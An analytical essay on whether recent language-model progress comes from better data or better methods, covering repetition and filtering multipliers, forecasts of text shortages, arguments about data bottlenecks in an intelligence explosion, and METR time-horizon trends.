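Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of web text and enough compute to process 4 trillion. Without filtering, the developer can train on the full dataset four times. Keeping only the best tenth leaves 100 billion tokens, which the same compute would cover 40 times. Four passes over the full dataset are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens under the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, and 40 passes over the filtered set are worth about 1.5 trillion. The filtered tokens would therefore have to be about 2.5 times as useful as the average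 ones for filtering to break even.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows this reversal in models trained on images with captions. At the smallest budget, keeping only the top 10 to 20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. At 20 times that budget, the order reversed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that for language models short of data, no existing filter is likely to beat training on the whole of Common Crawl with enough compute.

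The multiplier of 12.0 may therefore be too high for large models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. Most historical web collections in that comparison were within a factor of 3 of one another, though a factor of 10 was claimed for the best new one. Those collections predate UltraFineWeb, and Gundlach's team cites Patel's experiment as a sign that newer datasets could matter more.

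### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

The benefit of a method can also depend on scale, in the opposite direction. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, on the same web text. Above an irreducible loss of 1.9, the Transformers' loss fell as compute to the power −0.093, and the LSTMs' as compute to the power −0.067. If an LSTM uses compute C, the factor by which a Transformer can undercut it is therefore proportional to

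$$C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}\approx C^{0.28}$$

Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. A statistical estimate like that of Ho and colleagues counts this growth as continuing algorithmic progress, even if nobody invents anything after the Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolating to 2023 budgets, account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction, which gave models more text and fewer parameters for the same compute, contributes 3.7. The other changes together contribute 2.6. The first two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had extrapolated a gain of about 22,000 times, which leaves a factor of 6.5 for better data, better tokenisers, other innovations and errors in the extrapolation.

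Those errors could be large. The Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, and the paper's first version put it at 6,930. The finding that a few big changes produced most of the gain is more robust than the total, because it held in all these variants. But the list of scale-dependent methods may be too short. Gundlach's team assumed a constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. It was 7 times at 10²² operations in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ in the other.

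The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because Gundlach assumes that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

This removes much of the apparent conflict with Patel's experiment, which started in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a Transformer. The team also chose the best balance of parameters and text for every combination, so the Chinchilla correction couldn't show up either. The 3.7 therefore excludes the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. By their fitted curves, a Transformer at 10¹⁹ operations is roughly 50 times as efficient as an LSTM, about four times the gain from better datasets. Over a period that started in 2016, better methods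 would probably account for more of the progress than better data.

### Held-out loss or test scores?

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how progress was measured. Ho's and Gundlach's teams measured loss on a fixed kind of text, while Patel's team measured test scores. Loss on ordinary web pages counts every token, including those in adverts and forum chatter. Training on a dataset filtered for educational pages may make a model slightly worse at predicting such text but much better at answering exam questions. In that case, training methods will appear to explain most of the improvement in loss, while data will appear to explain a larger share of the improvement in exam-style test scores.

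Patel's team couldn't compare each model's loss on its own held-out text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Using the same text for every model would have avoided that problem but favoured some datasets over others, as the Wikipedia example shows. Tests can also favour some datasets. Training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers, program code and patents, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES mostly tests general English prose. Loss and OLMES scores also ranked two training recipes differently at the largest budget, where the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the older GPT-2 recipe on OLMES but had a lower loss on held-out educational web text.

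The multiplier for a single improvement can vary a lot even between benchmarks. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes a method for choosing training text to suit a given task. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the method reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.54 to 2.65, depending on which other method it was compared with. On XStoryCloze, a test of choosing story endings, the factor reached 3.7 compared with random selection.

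Even if a laboratory uses the same held-out text for years, it can't tell from the loss alone what caused an improvement. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. More compute, better training code and better methods could all contribute to such an acceleration.

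Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

### The case for data, and the replies

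Before the experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued that most so-called algorithmic progress is progress in data, and had proposed almost exactly this test. Millidge thinks Qwen3 performs far better than the much older Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up, mainly because Qwen3's training data includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge compares this to raising a child solely to prepare for one exam. Laboratories also buy expert-written examples and practice tasks from companies such as Surge AI, which had revenue of over $1 billion according to Epoch AI.

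Byrnes (2026) reaches a similar split by a rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Training a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests cost about $43,000 in 2019 and costs about $73 with the nanochat recipe. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold drop in cost combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient software and 8 from better data. Byrnes chose these numbers to fit the total, so they add little independent evidence. Byrnes also thinks that, apart from the Transformer itself, learning methods have improved by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. That is close to the 24% a year for recipes in Patel's experiment.

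Some readers took the paper by Gundlach and colleagues as evidence against Millidge, because it explains most of the measured gain without better data. But the paper measured loss and didn't test a change of dataset, so it can't settle the matter. Fogelson, a co-author, replied that the paper doesn't claim data must fill the remaining gap, or that it explains improvements in capability more broadly.

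Data and method are often hard to separate even in principle. A filter that produces a better dataset is itself a method that someone had to invent. AlphaGo Zero learned from games that a new training method produced. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning were of little use to language models until the training method worked. When two improvements are each nearly useless without the other, no experiment can show which of them caused the gain.

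Distillation makes it even harder to attribute progress. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. That is a more than 30-fold reduction in compute, but only if the teacher's training is left out. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent methods have both been important, but isn't convinced that data explains everything, since some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

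Comparing past models rarely answers this question, because data and methods changed together. In a discussion of Byrnes's article, one reader pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same HellaSwag scores, and saw this as evidence that Gopher's methods were better. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, and deciding between them would require training new models with Gopher's recipe on the later models' data.

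## What does the distinction imply for forecasts of capability growth?

Many forecasts of AI capability start from computing power. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only about 3%. Larger training runs work best with more text, so developers will eventually have to reuse text. A forecaster needs to know when that will happen and how much optimisation on the same text can still improve capability.

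### How much text there is

In the first version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that language models would be using all the available high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) moved the median date to 2028 in a revised version.

The revised estimate starts from the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. It has about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so simple multiplication gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published median, from a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion:

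| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | none given |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | none given |

Much of this text is too poor to be useful. Based on earlier filtering experiments, the team thinks developers can use 10 to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. Training on that text several times then has the same effect as having two to five times as much of it. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

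The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. They had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and at that rate a single training run would use the whole effective stock after just under four years. The team's full projection also allows for limits on the growth of compute, and its 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. Developers who overtrain their models, using extra text so that a smaller model will do, get there sooner. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter the date is 2027, and with a hundred times it is 2025. (The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 used ten times.)

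The projected date for running out of text moved from 2024 to 2028 because of findings about existing text, not the discovery of new text. Other researchers had shown that models can train on the same text several times, and that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections, which made the estimated stock of good text five times larger. A forecast of when text will run out therefore depends partly on how well developers are expected to use it.

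### The years that a multiplier buys

A developer who uses 20 tokens per parameter, and whose compute follows C ≈ 6ND, needs

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

tokens for a compute budget C. If C quadruples every year, D doubles. A method that makes each unique token worth m fresh ones therefore postpones the shortage by log₂ m years. These are the results for three multipliers from the earlier experiments on repetition and on extra computation:

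| Method | Multiplier | Years bought |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the corpus | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles, in the limit of unlimited compute | 5.17 | 2.4 |
| q0, with 960 passes in total | 12.9 | 3.7 |

The number of years depends on the assumed growth rate. If compute only doubled each year, every figure would be twice as large. If training sets kept growing at their historical rate of 2.4 times a year, the figures would be about a fifth smaller.

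Adding the 1.9 years to 2028 would double-count repetition, because that date already includes a factor of two to five for it. Much of the 12.9 multiplier overlaps with that factor too. Four ordinary passes with the Slowrun model already reach 4.0 on the same scale, and the remaining factor of 3.2 is equivalent to 1.7 years. The 5.17 multiplier is a gain beyond ordinary repetition, since the Stanford baseline already repeated its text, but it is a limit that no finite amount of compute reaches. The best ensemble the team trained had a multiplier of 3.75, which equals 1.9 years.

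Each of these gains also happens only once. After a developer adopts a method, its need for text keeps doubling from a lower level, so data efficiency would have to double every year to prevent a shortage permanently.

The methods differ widely in how much compute they use. Four passes over a corpus process four units of text and are equivalent to 3.7 units of fresh text, so they use only about 8% more compute than training on that much fresh text. The 960 passes of q0 processed 96 billion tokens and were equivalent to about 1.29 billion fresh ones, which is 74 times as much compute as training a model of the same size on the fresh tokens. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 74-fold increase takes 3.1 years, so the method saves 3.7 years' growth in text but uses up 3.1 years' growth in compute.

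The least certain assumption is that the multipliers hold for large datasets. Q Labs measured its multiplier on 100 million tokens and the Stanford team started from 200 million, but the effective stock is more than a million times larger. The factor of 3.7 is more reliable because Muennighoff and colleagues tested four passes on 44 billion tokens.

A developer can also keep the text fixed and put all new compute into larger models. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this can improve performance as much as a hundredfold increase in compute split between model size and text, or about 3.3 years of growth, before progress levels off. The limit follows from the Chinchilla law, under which limited model size and limited text add about equally to the loss when a developer splits compute optimally. An infinitely large model would remove only the part due to model size, so it would only about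 halve the loss above the irreducible level.

### What the extra data does to the loss

Several years of extra data growth may sound like several years of normal progress, but the effect on the loss is modest. With the exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, ten times as much effective data multiplies the data term by

$$10^{-0.28}\approx 0.52$$

With the corrected exponent of 0.37, the factor is 0.43. With either exponent, a tenfold multiplier, which adds 3.3 years, only about halves one term of the loss.

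That term is already small at the scale of recent models. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, and for that amount the corrected law gives a data term of about 0.03, compared with an irreducible loss of 1.82. Ten times as much text would lower the loss by about 0.02. (The original constants give about 0.04. Both figures extrapolate the law far beyond the runs behind it.)

A forecaster could draw opposite conclusions from this. If capability follows the loss, a shortage of text hardly matters any more, because even abundant text would bring little improvement. But if small reductions in loss can greatly improve what a model can do, a shortage could hold capability back substantially. The law can't show which conclusion is right because it doesn't include performance on tasks.

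### Slower progress or only a delay?

Villalobos and colleagues argue that public, human-written text can't sustain the growth of language models beyond this decade, but they also expect developers to find a way around the problem. Both claims can be true, because progress could continue but more slowly than it would with more text. In 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would halt the scaling of AI systems at 10%.

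Paid writing, private text and model output are possible substitutes for public text. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed platforms could bring the total stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But using them would seriously violate people's privacy, and no single company controls them all. OpenAI's models alone reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl.

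Models can generate enough text to train on, but its limited value for training is an obstacle. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, text from a model trained on the same corpus improved test accuracy a little under half as much as fresh text did. Villalobos and colleagues considered generated data most promising where a program can check the results, as in mathematics and programming.

They also expected laboratories to spend more on data as it became scarce relative to compute. That seems to be happening. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

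### Forethought's argument

If AI systems take over AI research, each advance could speed up the next. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and a *software* intelligence explosion if it comes from better methods and data while the amount of compute stays roughly constant. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data would slow this process but not stop it from accelerating.

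The article distinguishes between shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. When quantity is short, the developer needs more examples of a kind it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. When quality is short, it needs better demonstrations of the same skills, such as expert solutions to difficult mathematics problems. When coverage is short, the data doesn't contain a skill at all. A collection of finished financial models, for example, doesn't show how an analyst builds one. The multipliers in the table above address only quantity, because repeating a finished financial model fifty times doesn't add the missing steps.

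Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to hold back a software intelligence explosion. Better software achieves the same capability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same text across experiments. The square-root formula supports this view. Data needs double every year only because compute quadruples, so if compute stays constant, so does the optimal amount of text.

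Data quality is a greater concern. Forethought calls the best data that people can readily supply the "human-quality ceiling". Most past improvements moved training data towards this ceiling. Developers filtered out poor pages, hired experts to write solutions, and built practice tasks from existing software. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they have nobody left to copy and must produce better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or setting themselves harder tasks.

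The self-play programs for Go show that such examples can exist. Forethought adds that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. In some areas developers already work close to the ceiling, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

Coverage becomes a problem when AI systems invent new methods. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have trained on millions of explanations, questions and programs that use it, whereas a new invention would have only the inventor's description. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". Similarly, in Sheikh's small experiment with multiplication in base 7, repeating a few examples taught the new skill much less well than training on many different ones. An AI system could write the missing explanations itself, as researchers have already done for small collections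 of articles, but that takes compute.

Forethought concludes that these problems are unlikely to make a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. The argument depends on the slowdown being about the same at every stage. If the first round of improvement takes 10 months and each later round takes 80% as long as the one before, all the rounds together take 50 months. A lack of data that made every round 50% longer would raise the total to 75 months, but each round would still be shorter than the last.

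If the handicap instead grows by 25% with each round, every round takes as long as the one before and there is no acceleration. Forethought gives a reason to expect a constant handicap, since human examples are missing at every stage above human level, but it offers no measurements. The assumption is most doubtful for work whose results are slow to appear or hard to judge, because the difficulty of checking may grow faster than AI systems' ability to do it. There are already signs of this weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. AI systems would need to write good tests of this kind to produce training data above the human ceiling.

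Another objection concerns methods whose benefit grows with scale, such as the Transformer. Models of an intelligence explosion include a number for how much software progress a given increase in research effort produces. Progress accelerates only if this number is above 1, and Epoch AI notes that the published estimates fall both above and below 1. If software would have improved half as fast without growth in training compute, the number would halve, for instance from 1.4 to 0.7. Forethought accepts that this could well prevent an explosion but classifies the problem as a shortage of compute. That classification is debatable, since one of the largest scale-dependent gains, the Chinchilla correction, came from training on more text.

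Even after an intelligence explosion, AI systems would still need examples of ordinary jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience. Today's models might need much more, so Forethought relies on AI researchers inventing a method that learns as efficiently as people do. It notes that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that companies may refuse to share recordings of how they work.

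Recent evidence suggests that a lack of data hasn't yet slowed research inside one leading laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

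Forecasters responded by shortening their timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect AI systems to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The member of the group who expected the fastest progress had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, since limits on compute and scale-dependent methods could still take effect.

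### Three errors, checked against a capability trend

Capability forecasts increasingly rely on METR's time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks the model would complete half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the tasks take humans, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

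In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, the horizon of recent models grew about tenfold a year, or doubled about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

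This trend is a reason not to assume that capability stops growing when the dataset does. The 2022 forecast was that high-quality text would run short by 2024. Anyone who accepted it and assumed that capability depends on new text would have expected progress to slow from about then, but the doubling time fell by almost half.

But the trend doesn't show that models learned more from old text. Reinforcement learning drove much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, and laboratories also changed their data and used more compute on each answer. To test pretraining alone, researchers would need to measure time horizons for the same models before reinforcement learning, or for models trained on the same text with different amounts of optimisation.

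A rough calculation suggests that larger text collections could explain little of the trend. Suppose a task has many steps, and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. At 99% reliability per step, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.5% it has an even chance of completing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If the error rate fell in proportion to the data term of the loss, each halving would require about 7 to 12 times as much text, depending on the exponent. With text collections doubling every year, each halving would take 2.7 to 3.6 years, about nine to twelve times as long as the observed doubling time of 3.6 months. The assumed link between loss and error rate is only a guess, but it would have to be very wrong for growth in text to explain the trend.

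Assuming that later passes help as much as early ones is the opposite mistake. Four passes are worth 3.7 datasets of fresh text, or about 93% of a fresh dataset per pass. At that rate, 64 passes would be worth 59 datasets and add 5.9 years. The effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives only 16.1 datasets for 64 passes, or 4.0 years, and further passes add almost nothing. In the example based on the law by Lovelace and colleagues, 16 passes add only 1.4 years, less than the 1.8 years from four, because the model overfits.

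A forecaster who extrapolates the time-horizon trend could make the same error with reinforcement learning. If a developer raises the share of compute used for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over two years, while total compute quadruples each year, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold. Over the next two years it can grow at most 32-fold, even if all compute goes to reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether this will slow the trend, since better methods could make up the difference, but part of a rapid early rise may come from a one-time shift in how compute is allocated.

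Treating loss as a measure of capability is the most tempting of these errors, because scaling laws predict loss much more precisely than any available method predicts task performance. A forecaster who uses these laws has to predict loss from compute and data, then performance from loss. The second prediction worked fairly well for models trained on the same corpus. It fails when the data or the later stages of training change, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores. In the example with many steps, raising reliability by half a percentage point doubles the horizon, so performance on long tasks could improve rapidly while loss barely changes.

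Time horizons measure capability more directly than loss does, but they can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of difficulty. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that capability is improving at a constant rate.

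The growth rate looks reasonably solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. This is a significant weakness because longer tasks matter most for current models.

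The gap is bigger between tests and everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while much real research has unclear goals and depends on earlier conversations. The comparison is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to whole jobs, though it doesn't show that the trend is wrong for METR's own tasks.

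### Measurements that could reveal a late jump

Smooth trends are little comfort to someone worried about sudden changes, as the experiments on grokking showed. Some apparent jumps result from measuring too coarsely. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem in 0.1% of its attempts, and the rate doubles with every new version:

| Versions later | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 6.4% |
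| 9 | 51% |

Ordinary test scores stay almost flat for six versions and then reach 50%, even though the model improved steadily throughout. METR runs each task six times, so a model with a 0.1% success rate would fail all six runs more than 99% of the time.

Success rates over hundreds or thousands of attempts would reveal the early part of this rise. They would be most useful for tasks that a model currently always fails. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always failed around a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours. Where a task has a single right answer, it takes less compute to measure the probability the model assigns to that answer, which can rise long before it becomes the model's most likely answer. Researchers would need to check separately for lucky guesses, as with the competition problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

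Repeated attempts would not have revealed the late improvement on modular division, where held-out accuracy stayed close to chance for a long time. The network's parameters are more informative in such cases, because a late improvement may still be coming if their overall size keeps falling after the training loss has levelled off. Truong and colleagues predicted the delay on small tasks from such measurements, but nobody has shown that the method works for a large language model.

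Developers could also score familiar and unfamiliar questions separately, as Muckatira and colleagues did for grammar. An average over all questions would hide a gap between the two scores.

The amount of training data also matters. Training small models on several fractions of the data would show whether the dataset is close to the minimum size a task requires. If the time needed to learn the task rises steeply as the training set shrinks, adding a modest amount of data or changing the regularisation could suddenly improve a model that had seemed stuck.
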